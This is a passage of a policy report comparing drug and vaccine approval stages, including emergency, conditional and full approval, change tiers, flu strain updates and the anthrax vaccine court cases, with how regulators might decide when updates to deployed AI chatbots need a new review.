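# Provisional and full approval as a basis for safety requirements on continuously updated AI systems

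## What provisional approval, full approval and an AI update are

Approval regulation bars a company from selling a product, or letting people use it, until a government body has judged evidence about it, as with prescription medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as requiring two powers: the regulator can make the firm run tests, and can use the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. A 2023 US executive order made developers of the largest AI models report certain test results to the government, but it was not approval regulation because it gave no official the power to refuse permission based on those results.

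Medicines regulators often allow a product onto the market early, on incomplete evidence and with close monitoring, and decide on full approval later. Legislators and researchers have proposed licences for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models, which most laws identify by the computing power used to train them). Licensing these models raises a problem that drug regulators seldom face, because a chatbot may change several times in two months and keep its name. A vaccine stays the same substance over that time, and its maker has to show that it can produce consistent batches.

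### Provisional and full approval

Provisional approval is any permission that a regulator gives before the full evidence is in. There are three main kinds.

Investigational authorisation is permission to use an unapproved product in order to test it, with limits on who may receive it. US law bars companies from shipping a drug across state lines without an approved marketing application, so a company that wants to run trials in several states needs an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the company submits animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans, and commits to informed consent and ethics review. It then waits 30 days while the FDA checks for unreasonable risks.

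An emergency use authorisation (EUA) is US permission to use an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency. The FDA granted one for the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020. The legal bar is low. The product must be one that "may be effective", and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, according to *EUA of Vaccines*, a talk by the head of the FDA's vaccines centre (Marks, 2021). The agency asked for much more evidence for COVID-19 vaccines. It expected at least two months' follow-up for half the vaccinated people in the main trial, and a month's safety data on well over 3,000 of them, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained*. EUA status is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence supports a product.

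Conditional approval is permission to sell a product on incomplete evidence, with a duty to supply the rest. *Conditional marketing authorisation*, from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), reserves it for medicines that meet an unmet need, and the applicant must be able to provide the full data later. The permission lasts one year at a time, and the EMA reviews the company's outstanding obligations annually and publishes a list of them. For example, a doctor might prescribe a new drug to a patient with a rare cancer while the company is still running its large trial.

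Full approval requires the complete evidence specified by law. The FDA calls it licensure for vaccines, and the product must be "safe, pure, potent", with evidence from well-controlled trials. The agency licensed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for people aged 16 and over on 23 August 2021. EUPATI's *Non-standard marketing authorisations*, a course for patients, explains that a full authorisation in the EU lasts five years and, after one renewal, is usually unlimited. The regulator can still attach conditions, such as further safety studies.

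### Two things people call a mandate

A mandated safety measure is a legal duty on the maker or operator of a product to test it, monitor it, report harm or limit its use. A mandate to use, such as a state rule that hospital staff get vaccinated, is a legal duty on a person to take or use the product, though a newspaper headline can describe either duty in the same words.

Provisional status can strengthen the case for making a manufacturer collect data while weakening the case for making anyone take its product, because less is known about the product. Under an EUA, the FDA expects the manufacturer to follow up deaths, hospitalisations and other serious events among recipients, continue its trials and seek a full licence. The agency must also ensure, as far as practicable, that recipients know they have "the option to accept or refuse" the vaccine. So an argument that defeats a mandate to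 use a product may leave the manufacturer's duties unchanged.

The distinction also applies to software. A law that requires a chatbot's maker to report dangerous failures mandates a safety measure. A benefits office that accepts claims only through the chatbot in effect mandates its use.

### What can change in a deployed AI system

An update is any change to a deployed AI system, and a chatbot has many parts that its maker can change separately.

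The central part of an AI system is its model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A company can introduce a new model with new weights, as OpenAI did in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It can also fine-tune an existing model under the same name, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Engineers train the model on good answers, then have it write replies, score them against several measures of quality, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. GPT-4o received five major updates of this kind in its first year in ChatGPT. Each could combine many small adjustments that engineers had first tested individually.

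The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the company places at the start of every conversation, and changing a few words of it can affect how well the system works. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant, to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had found no harm, but after users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one measure. The company removed the instruction four days after shipping it.

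Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Some requests flagged by the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 go to a less capable model instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a change to the filters cut these switches on biology requests by about 85% in testing. Changes can also make filtering stricter. For example, Anthropic accepted that another new filter on the same model would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

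Tools are outside services that the model can use, such as web search or a user's calendar. Settings include how long the model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in January 2026 the company shortened the reasoning time on two settings of GPT-5.2. It also accidentally shortened the time on a third setting, "Extended", which it restored on 4 February.

An AI system can also change when the software and hardware that run the model change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists graphics-chip software, compilers, misdirected requests and quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save money, as causes. Some of these changes are mistakes. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which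 made the assistant forgetful. The bug passed human and automated review and lasted 15 days.

### What an outsider can see

| What changes | What a user, or a regulator without inspection powers, can see |
|---|---|
| New model, new name | The name in the menu, and usually an announcement |
| Retraining under the same name | Whatever the release notes mention; otherwise a vague shift in style or quality |
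| System prompt | Only the versions that the company publishes |
| Safety filters | Refusals and switches to another model, if the product displays them |
| Tools | Most of it, since users usually have to connect or select a tool |
| Settings | The options in the menu, but not how much reasoning lies behind each |
| Hardware, compression, bugs | Almost nothing directly |

Companies decide much of what appears in the right-hand column. Anthropic publishes a system prompt for its Claude apps, but this is one version, which some chats use when web search is off, and other versions stay private (Anthropic, *System prompts*). Fable 5 at first had invisible safeguards against people using it to develop rival frontier models. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to make them visible, Fortune (2026) reported. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had hidden them because people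 can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent users. It still called hiding them the wrong choice.

Outsiders can also use statistics to look for changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that regulators check a service once and then assume that it keeps serving the same model. The team sent a single letter every hour for more than four months to 189 API endpoints (addresses through which other software reaches a model) and recorded the probabilities returned for the next token, or word-fragment. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. On live services, it flagged 37 suspected changes, which the researchers could not confirm. When they had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details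 and two never replied. The method also needs the service to return probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace did so.

The 2026 study gets round that limit by using inputs on which two possible next tokens tie. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the odds between two tokens with scores *a* and *b* are *e* raised to the power (*a* − *b*)/*T*, where *T* is a setting called temperature. With *T* = 1, a gap of 0.01 between the scores leaves the odds almost even, but with *T* = 0.001 the same gap makes them about 22,000 to one. To find ties, the researchers sent random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that drew different answers. If a later change to the model shifts either score even slightly, one of the two tokens becomes nearly certain, and anybody can see that from the answers alone.

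Neither method can distinguish a software upgrade from a retrained model, or a harmful change from a good one. Both also monitor the API, whereas most of the public uses an app with its own prompt, filters and tools. Anthropic's three mistakes in spring 2026 affected its apps and coding tools but not the API, so monitoring the API would not have detected them.

### A month in the life of an invented chatbot

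Suppose a regulator tests a chatbot called Wren and gives it full approval on 1 September. The reference version on file is the exact version the regulator examined. It has one set of weights, one system prompt, one set of filters, web search as its only tool, and long reasoning by default.

On 2 September the company adds a line to the system prompt asking for replies of under 100 words. The regulator's testers had asked Wren about mixing medicines and passed it partly because its long answers ended with a warning, which the short answers leave out. It is therefore unclear whether this is still the approved product, though most people would say it is because the model is identical.

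On 6 September the company shortens the default reasoning time because users find Wren slow. In one sense the approved product is still on sale, since anyone can switch back to the approved setting, but few people will. When Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, most users kept the new one.

On 10 September it loosens the biology filter, which has been blocking students' homework. The model has not changed, and Wren is more useful. Whether Wren is still the approved product depends on why the regulator was satisfied about the risk of dangerous biology. If the regulator relied on the filter, part of the case for approval no longer holds.

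On 15 September Wren gains access to users' email. It answers questions as it did the day before, but it can now act on its own bad advice as well as give it. The regulator assessed Wren before it had this ability, and no test in the file covers sending a message to somebody's employer.

On 19 September the company fine-tunes the model to sound warmer and releases it, still under the name Wren. Nearly every weight has changed slightly, but users notice only a friendlier tone. The company tested the new version against the 18 September version, not the version on file.

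On 23 September engineers compress the weights to cut costs. Nobody at the company thinks of this as an update, so there is no release note. After complaints about the warm tone, the company restores the original, uncompressed weights on 25 September. It is unclear whether Wren is approved again, because the model matches the file exactly but the prompt, the default, the filter and the email access do not.

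On 30 September a new model replaces the old one under the same name, and users' open conversations continue on it, much as OpenAI moved conversations when it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026. Few people would call the new model the approved product, though it could be the safest version of Wren that month.

Real products change at least this fast. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have entries for 14 days in October 2026. One is about a new way to pay in Vietnam, which safety regulators don't need to know about. Others are about GPT-6, access to iCloud mail, and agents that text their users unprompted.

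Which updates to Wren need a new review depends on what the regulator approved. If it approved the weights, it would review the warm tone, the compression and the new model, but would not be told about the email access. If it approved the whole configuration, it would have to review every change, including repairs that users need quickly. A regulator could instead approve a standard of behaviour, and Wren would stay approved as long as it met that standard. This comes closest to what people want from approval, but it depends heavily on the tests, and Anthropic's tests missed the problem with its 100-word limit for weeks.

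A re-approval trigger is the rule that determines which changes need a new review. Versions of it already exist. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which US regulators approve along with a medical device, lists future changes that need no new submission. The EU AI Act uses "substantial modification" for a change that requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A trigger that looks at one change at a time can miss cumulative drift, in which many small updates each pass alone but add up to a different product. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its trouble with GPT-4o, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

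Several kinds of evidence bear on where to put the trigger. Statutes set out what makers must do at each stage, but don't show whether makers comply. Court rulings settle who may compel whom under a particular law, and apply to AI only by analogy. The history of provisional approvals shows how often companies finished the required studies, mostly for products that stayed the same. Existing rules for devices, cars and bank models show that regulators can write triggers for changing products, though usually for narrower ones than a chatbot. Recent AI releases show what companies disclose and how they behave under pressure, but the cases are few and the information comes largely from the companies themselves. Experiments can measure whether tests catch a bad update, but only for the models and tests the researchers chose. Theory can predict how companies would respond to a given rule, if its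 assumptions hold.

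## What drug and vaccine law requires at each stage of approval

US and EU law sets how much evidence a company needs for investigational, emergency, conditional and full approval, what it must do afterwards, and how the regulator can withdraw approval.

### Investigational use

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* lets a company start its trial after the 30-day wait unless the FDA objects. To stop a trial, the FDA must issue a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way.

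The FDA can put a first trial in people on hold if participants would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the doctors named in the application lack the right training, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. It can also stop a later trial whose design clearly cannot answer its question. During a hold the company may not enrol new participants, and doctors should take existing participants off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. An official can give the order by telephone and send the written reasons up to 30 days later. Although a trial can first start without a reply from the FDA, a company must wait for the agency's explicit agreement to restart one after a hold, even if the agency misses its deadline for replying.

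Every participant must normally give informed consent. Researchers have to tell participants that the treatment is experimental, what the foreseeable risks and alternatives are, and that they can refuse or leave without penalty. There are narrow exceptions, such as testing an emergency treatment on patients who cannot consent, but the company must first file a separate application and wait for written permission.

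Each phase of trials exposes more people to the drug. The first usually involves 20 to 80 people, the second no more than several hundred, and the third up to several thousand. During the trials, the company may not advertise the drug as safe or effective, or sell it commercially. It may charge participants only with the FDA's permission, and only to recover direct costs. It also may not prolong a trial once the results look good enough to support a marketing application, which stops it from using testing as a long-term way to distribute the drug.

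The company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. It must also send certain changes to the trial to the FDA and get an ethics board's approval before making them. In the later phases, these are changes that significantly affect participants' safety, the scope of the trial or its scientific quality, such as a higher dose or the loss of a control group. If a change removes an immediate hazard, the company can make it at once and report it afterwards, as with an emergency software patch.

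### Emergency use

An EUA depends on a government declaration as well as on the product itself. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code) lets the health secretary declare that circumstances justify emergency use. An official must first identify an emergency or a serious threat of one, usually involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. For COVID-19, the secretary determined in February 2020 that there was a public health emergency or the potential for one, and made the declaration for drugs and vaccines on 27 March.

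The FDA can then authorise a product only if it meets the "may be effective" standard, its benefits outweigh its risks, it targets an agent that can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The evidence for an emergency use authorization (EUA) must include well-controlled trials only "if available". Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021), in a law journal article, quote FDA guidance that the "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than approval does. An EUA also requires that there be no adequate, approved and available alternative, so one company's full approval can weaken the case for another company's EUA.

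As far as the emergency allows, the FDA must attach certain conditions to every EUA for an unapproved product. Health workers and recipients must be told that the product has only emergency authorisation, what its significant risks are and how much is still unknown. Recipients must also be told of their right to refuse and any consequences of refusing. Courts later had to interpret the wording on consequences when employers required vaccination. The FDA must also set conditions for reporting harm, and must require manufacturers to keep records and give the agency access to them.

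Other conditions are optional. The FDA can limit who distributes, gives and receives the product, restrict advertising, and require further data on safety and effectiveness. It can also relax its usual rules on manufacturing quality. Use under an EUA does not legally count as a clinical trial, so the information given to recipients replaces the trial consent rules.

An EUA has no expiry date and lasts until the government ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorisation. The FDA can revoke it when the emergency is over, when the product no longer meets the criteria, or when "other circumstances" make it appropriate to protect the public. A patient who has already started treatment can continue afterwards if the doctor thinks it necessary. If an authorisation lasts more than a year, the government must explain to the maker in writing what is preventing full approval. The statute sets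 no deadline for full approval, and it leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, which makes them hard to challenge in court.

### Accelerated and conditional approval

Accelerated approval is the main US form of conditional approval. It covers drugs that treat serious or life-threatening conditions and offer an advantage over existing treatments. The company must still run good trials, but they may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, instead of the benefit patients care about, such as longer life. The surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict that benefit. In 2005, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Fluarix, a flu vaccine, because it raised antibody levels. The maker then had to run a trial to show that it prevented flu.

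Under section 506(c) of the Act, a company must usually complete confirmatory trials after accelerated approval. Since a December 2022 amendment, the FDA can require that these trials be under way before it grants approval. The company must report its progress every 180 days and send the FDA its advertising in advance. If a confirmatory trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a shortened procedure that gives the company notice, a meeting and an appeal. Many companies have been late with these trials.

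The EU's conditional marketing authorisation rests on Regulation 726/2004. The EMA must find that the medicine meets an unmet need, that full data are likely to follow, that the benefits outweigh the risks on the data it has, and that having the medicine now is better than waiting. At each annual renewal, the EMA reviews the company's "specific obligations", which are named studies with deadlines, and considers whether to change them. The European Commission can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and can fine a company that neglects its obligations.

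The EU used this route for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine on 21 December 2020, ten days after the FDA granted its EUA. The main trial was the same, but the legal duties were different. The company had to renew the European authorisation every year, while the American one had no fixed end date. The EU converted its authorisation to a standard one in October 2022.

### Full approval

Section 505(d) of the Act requires evidence that a drug is safe and "substantial evidence" that it is effective, which means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including trials in people. The FDA has traditionally expected two such trials, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one with confirmatory evidence. Vaccines and other biological products, which come from living material, need a licence under section 351 of the Public Health Service Act, and the factory must also meet standards. The FDA treats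 effectiveness as part of potency, although the licensing standard does not mention effectiveness by name.

The table sets the five permissions side by side.

| Permission | Evidence required | Duties on the maker | Limits on distribution | Duration | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigational (US) | Animal data, manufacturing details and a trial plan without unreasonable risk | Get consent; report serious reactions within 15 days, deaths within 7; report yearly | Trial participants only; no advertising or commercial sale | While the trials run | Clinical hold or termination, at once if there is immediate danger |
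| EUA (US) | Reasonable belief that the product may be effective and that benefits outweigh risks | Inform recipients; report harm; keep records open to the FDA | The FDA can decide who supplies, gives and receives it | No fixed term | Declaration ends, or the FDA revokes |
| Accelerated approval (US) | Well-controlled trials showing an effect on a surrogate | Run confirmatory trials; report every 180 days; send in advertising early | Usually ordinary sale | No fixed term | Shortened withdrawal procedure |
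| Conditional authorisation (EU) | Benefits outweigh risks on incomplete data; unmet need | Complete named studies by set dates | Usually ordinary prescription | One year, renewable | Lapse, suspension or revocation |
| Full approval (US) | Substantial evidence of effectiveness; evidence of safety | Report harm; run any further studies the FDA requires; report changes | Ordinary sale; doctors may prescribe for unapproved uses | No fixed term | Notice and a hearing; immediate suspension for an imminent hazard |

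The maker's duties after release are often heavier at the provisional stages. A company running a trial has 7 days to report an unexpected death that its drug may have caused, but after full approval it usually has 15 days to report a serious unexpected reaction. A company with accelerated approval must run a trial and send the FDA regular progress reports, while one with full approval may not have to do either.

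Manufacturing is an exception, because the FDA can relax its quality rules more freely under an EUA than for a licensed product. Heavier duties also do not ensure that a company moves on to full approval. WTTW's *FDA Approves Updated COVID-19 Shots but Limits Access for Some Kids* (2025) reported that by August 2025, more than four years after the first EUA, Pfizer had not sought full approval for its doses for children under 5. An AI law that copied the EUA would need a deadline, such as the EU's yearly renewal, or a company could stay provisional for as long as it wanted.

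### Which changes need a new approval

After full approval, a company must still tell the FDA about every change to what the agency approved. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application) covers drugs, and *Changes to an approved application* covers vaccines and other biological products. The two sets of rules are almost identical, and both sort changes by their potential to harm the product's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness.

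| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | File a supplement and wait for approval before distributing | New formula; new cell line or seed virus; new sterilisation method |
| Moderate | File a supplement and wait 30 days | Replacing equipment with a similar but not identical type in making a biological product |
| Minimal | Describe it in the next annual report | Removing a colouring; longer shelf life under an agreed testing plan |

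The company first judges which tier a change belongs in. For a moderate change, the FDA can reply within the 30 days that the change needs full approval or that information is missing, and the company must then hold the product back. The FDA learns of minor changes after they are made. If a vaccine maker repeatedly breaks the rules, the FDA can require it to get advance approval for any change.

Whatever the tier, the company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before distributing the resulting product. For vaccines, it must show through tests that the change did no harm. A company making a minor change does not have to wait for the regulator before distributing the product, but it must still assess the change and report it.

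Changes that make a product safer can take effect sooner than changes that might make it less safe. A company that learns of a new side effect can strengthen the warning on the label immediately and file the paperwork at the same time, but it normally needs approval before weakening a warning. This distinction is useful for AI, because a rule that delayed every update equally would also delay safety fixes.

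A company can also agree on its tests with the FDA in advance by submitting a protocol that describes a type of manufacturing change, the tests it will run and the results that count as acceptable. The protocol needs approval, but later changes of that type may drop to a lower tier. For example, a vaccine maker that expects to replace filling machines every few years could agree on the tests once. The FDA's PCCPs for medical devices apply a similar idea to software.

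Some changes are too big for a supplement. One kind of drug application relies partly on studies that the applicant did not run. A company with this kind of application cannot use a supplement to switch to a different active ingredient. It has to file a new application because the law treats the result as a different drug.

The maker of Wren, the invented chatbot, changed it eight times in September, and the tiers for manufacturing changes fit some of those changes better than others. Loosening the biology filter looks like relaxing a specification, which usually needs advance approval. Compressing the weights looks like changing equipment, so it might need 30 days' notice. Giving Wren access to email has no good counterpart among manufacturing changes. It is closer to adding a new use to a drug's label, which normally requires trials.

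The waiting times suit continuously updated AI systems poorly. If the company had given notice of the compression on 23 September, it could not have introduced it before 23 October, more than three weeks after it replaced the model. A company that updates weekly would probably make almost all its changes under advance protocols, so the regulator would mainly judge the tests.

The annual report gives some protection against cumulative drift in biological products because the company must list its minor changes in the order it made them. An FDA reviewer can therefore see a year's changes together, though no rule sets how many minor changes amount to a major one.

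### The yearly change of flu strains

A regulator can approve a new version of an influenza vaccine every year without requiring a new efficacy trial. Flu viruses mutate quickly, so a vaccine against last winter's strains may protect poorly against this winter's. Manufacturers therefore replace one or more strains in most years.

The flu vaccine cycle for the northern winter begins in February, when the World Health Organization recommends strains based on samples from many countries. The FDA then chooses the strains for US vaccines, usually after a public meeting of its advisers. Manufacturers that grow their vaccine in eggs or cells obtain a suitable virus for each new strain and use it to prepare a seed, the stock for the whole year's production.

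A new seed virus for a flu vaccine is a major change under the rules for biological products, so the company must file a supplement and cannot ship the new vaccine until the FDA approves it. The supplement must describe the change, the tests and their results. The FDA and the company measure how much haemagglutinin, the virus's main surface protein, the vaccine contains. A standard adult injection has 15 micrograms for each strain. The FDA checks batches before release, and the first doses usually go out in summer.

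When the strains in a flu vaccine are updated, the manufacturer does not have to repeat the trial that showed the vaccine prevents flu. That trial would take a winter, because it depends on people catching flu, and the virus might have changed by the time the results came in. The FDA instead relies on the factory, method and dose staying the same, and on long experience with how people respond to a measured amount of the vaccine's protein.

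The strain change therefore goes through the strictest tier of review but needs only modest evidence. A regulator can likewise require approval for each major version of an AI model and ask only for a short set of tests, provided that those tests predict the outcomes it cares about. People who argue about AI updates often confuse the tier of review with the amount of evidence, and assume that sending a model back to the regulator means repeating every test.

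Flu vaccines do not fully meet that condition. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention measures protection each season and found that the vaccine cut medical visits for flu by about 60% in 2010–11 but by only 19% in 2014–15, when the main circulating strain had drifted away from the one in the vaccine. Manufacturing tests done in summer could not have shown this drop. The approach is tolerable because a poorly matched flu vaccine is still about as safe as a well matched one. The same may not be true of an updated chatbot, because retraining can make a model more dangerous as well as less useful. Nobody has a measurement for chatbots that is as well understood as the dose of haemagglutinin.

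### What the FDA changed for COVID-19 vaccines in 2025

The FDA had treated updated COVID-19 vaccines much like flu vaccines. The original trials in 2020 and 2021 tested whether the vaccines prevented illness. For later versions, the agency relied on antibody levels and on observational studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

Vinay Prasad, who became head of the FDA's vaccines centre in May 2025, changed this together with the agency's commissioner. Under their policy, antibody data would still be enough for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that raised their risk. For healthy younger people, a company would need a randomised trial showing that the vaccine prevented illness.

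The FDA applied the policy to Pfizer's vaccine on 27 August 2025. The vaccine already had full approval for everyone aged 12 and over, and Pfizer had asked to add children aged 5 to 11 and update the formula to a newer strain, LP.8.1. The FDA approved the new formula, but only for people aged 65 and over and for those aged 5 to 64 with at least one high-risk condition. The approval no longer covered people aged 12 to 64 without such a condition.

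Prasad's *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2025) gives the reasons. He argued that the vaccine's possible benefit to a healthy person had shrunk because most people had already had the virus and the infection fatality rate had fallen about tenfold. A rare harm, such as inflammation of the heart muscle, could then outweigh that benefit. He called antibody levels a surrogate that does not always predict better health. He also distrusted observational studies, because people who choose vaccination tend to be healthier and more careful already.

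Prasad also rejected the comparison with flu, writing that SARS-CoV-2 evolves more slowly and that past infection gives longer-lasting protection against severe disease. That longer protection does weaken the case for vaccinating healthy people every year. Slower evolution mostly weakens the case for changing the strain, and it makes the original trials a better guide to the new version of the vaccine, since the new version differs less from the old one.

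The FDA's own reviewers had reached a different conclusion. The FDA's *Chair Review Memorandum* (2025) records that the studies in children met all their antibody targets, that the clinical team found no notable safety pattern, and that the review committee recommended approval for everyone aged 5 and over. More data of the same sort could not settle the disagreement, because the reviewers judged whether Pfizer had provided the evidence the FDA had agreed to accept, while Prasad asked whether that was still the right evidence to require in 2025. He had already narrowed the approvals of two other COVID-19 vaccines, from Novavax and Moderna, against reviewers' advice in May 2025, according to BioSpace's *Vinay Prasad Overruled Reviewers on Moderna's COVID-19 Shot for Kids*.

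Pfizer's vaccine had changed little, but the disease, the public's immunity and the head of the centre had changed. The tiers of review depend only on changes to the product, so none of these would have sent an unchanged vaccine back for review. The yearly update did bring it back to the FDA, which then reconsidered who should get the vaccine. An AI regulator would have the same opportunity at every update. This could be valuable when the risks have changed since the first approval, but it also gives a company a reason to avoid filing updates, including good ones.

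The full approval now came with four new studies that Pfizer agreed to run, listed in FDA's *Supplement Approval* (2025). One was a placebo-controlled trial in healthy people aged 50 to 64, due to start by 30 November 2025 and to report by the end of January 2027. Two would measure safety and antibodies in the approved groups, and the fourth would test for lingering vaccine protein in the blood. Pfizer thus took on duties for a licensed vaccine that resemble those of conditional approval, though it could still sell the vaccine to the approved groups while the studies ran.

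On the same day, the FDA ended the remaining EUAs for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) relies on the clause about other circumstances, citing the approved vaccines now available for some people in each age group and the fall in severe disease. The FDA did not find that the products had failed the "may be effective" test, and it said that safety concerns were not the basis for the decision.

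Pfizer had objected in July, when its EUA covered children from 6 months to 11 years. It said that doctors and parents might take the revocation as a sign of hidden safety problems, and that children partway through a course of its vaccine would lack clear guidance. The FDA replied that official guidance on switching brands already existed and that the government could update it. Pfizer also warned that children under 5 would depend on a single manufacturer. The FDA agreed but said Pfizer had given no indication that Moderna could not meet demand. Finally, Pfizer said parents would lose a vaccine with a lower dose of mRNA, and the FDA answered that no evidence showed the lower dose was better.

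In its replies, the FDA discussed supply for children with a high-risk condition, whom Moderna's approval covered. It said much less about healthy children, who had no approved vaccine to replace the one under the EUA. After 27 August, no COVID-19 vaccine had FDA approval or authorization for healthy people under 65. Doctors could still prescribe them an approved vaccine off-label, but pharmacists might be reluctant to give it, WTTW reported.

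Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, presented the revocations as an end to vaccine mandates. He said that EUAs were "once used to justify broad mandates" (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use*) and that people who wanted a vaccine could still get one after consulting a doctor (CIDRAP, *FDA OKs updated COVID vaccines*). But revoking an EUA does not by itself repeal any employer's or state's mandate.

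Prasad went further in a memo to staff on 28 November 2025. According to BioCentury's *FDA's Vinay Prasad, in his own words* (2025), he asserted that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 children, and used this to support a plan to stop relying on antibody surrogates and to require randomised trials before approving most vaccines. Applied strictly to yearly strain changes, that plan would have ended the flu model, because the trial of each new version would take longer than the version's useful life.

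In August 2026 the FDA approved the next COVID-19 update, a Pfizer formula against the newer XFG strain, for the same groups as the year before. PMLiVE reported that the approval was based on evidence already on file, manufacturing data, and laboratory results showing a strong immune response. The FDA had therefore kept the quick route for new strains and tightened the rules on who could receive them.

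That route still depends on knowing which strains are circulating. Before the FDA's advisers met in May 2026 to choose the strain, agency staff warned that their data were limited because health departments were sequencing fewer samples and sharing them more slowly, according to Reuters' *FDA advisers to weigh composition of COVID vaccines for 2026-2027*. The most recent national figures were a month old. A company can test an update thoroughly and still design it for the wrong conditions if nobody tracks how those conditions have changed.

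## What courts have said about mandates that rest on provisional approval

Approval status matters most to people who are ordered to use the product. US courts have ruled on such orders mainly in lawsuits over the military's anthrax vaccine in the 2000s and over COVID-19 vaccines from 2021. Courts blocked a mandate because of provisional status only where Congress had passed a law that directly bound whoever issued the mandate.

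### The anthrax vaccine

In 1998 the US Department of Defense began ordering troops to take Anthrax Vaccine Adsorbed, which had been licensed since 1970. Troops who refused risked a court martial. The department feared an attack with airborne spores, which cause inhalation anthrax, but the vaccine's label did not specify any route of infection. The best evidence came from a 1950s trial in 1,249 textile workers, which recorded 26 cases of anthrax, mostly skin infections. Only five workers caught inhalation anthrax. None of the five had received the vaccine, but the FDA's expert panel considered five cases too few to assess protection against that form.

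Also in 1998, Congress passed section 1107 of title 10, after concerns that investigational drugs might have caused unexplained illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. The section bars the military from giving troops an investigational drug, or a drug "unapproved for its applied use", without their consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, only the president can waive this requirement, and only for a particular military operation.

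Six service members and civilian contractors sued under this law in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2003), and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered whether the 1970 licence covered inhalation anthrax. The government conceded that a vaccine can be licensed for one purpose and investigational for another. Judge Emmet Sullivan found that the FDA had never formally decided whether the licence covered inhalation anthrax. The agency had proposed in 1985 to confirm the licence but had not finished the process, and the manufacturer's 1996 application to study the vaccine against inhalation anthrax was still open. In 1997 an FDA official had written that the Pentagon's broad reading of the licence was "not inconsistent with the current label", but the judge did not accept an informal letter as the agency's decision. On 22 December 2003 he temporarily barred the Pentagon from vaccinating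 troops without consent. He noted that a presidential waiver would settle the matter quickly, but the Pentagon never obtained one.

Eight days later the FDA issued a final order declaring the vaccine safe and effective whatever the route of infection, and the judge lifted the ban for everyone except the six plaintiffs. He later threw out that order in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2004) because the FDA had not invited public comment on it, as its own rules required. The public had last been able to comment in 1986, on a proposal about people who worked with animal hides and hair, and could not have guessed then that the FDA would extend its finding to a biological attack. The judge did not decide whether the vaccine worked, but he barred compulsory vaccination for everyone in the programme until the FDA followed the correct procedure.

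The Pentagon then asked for an EUA, and the FDA granted its first ever in January 2005. The FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Anthrax Vaccine Adsorbed* (2005) states that, without the court's order, the agency would not have considered the use unapproved. The FDA required the Pentagon to let people refuse without punishment or harm to their careers. In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2005), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia allowed voluntary vaccination on these terms without ruling on whether the EUA was lawful.

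The FDA meanwhile took public comments and issued a new order in December 2005. The ban was written to last only until the FDA properly classified the vaccine, so the new order ended it and made the government's appeal moot (*Doe v. Rumsfeld*, D.C. Cir. 2006).

| Date | Event | Could the Pentagon order people to take the vaccine? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2003 | Judge finds the vaccine investigational for inhalation anthrax | No |
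| 7 January 2004 | Judge lifts the ban after the FDA's final order | Yes, except the six plaintiffs |
| 27 October 2004 | Judge throws out the FDA's order | No |
| 6 April 2005 | Judge allows use under the EUA | No, volunteers only |
| 19 December 2005 | FDA issues a new order after public comment | Yes; the Pentagon announced in October 2006 that it would resume |

The vaccine's legal status changed five times in two years, although the vaccine itself did not. Most of these changes resulted from the FDA's paperwork and the court's response to it, and very little new science was involved.

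### Old evidence for a changed vaccine

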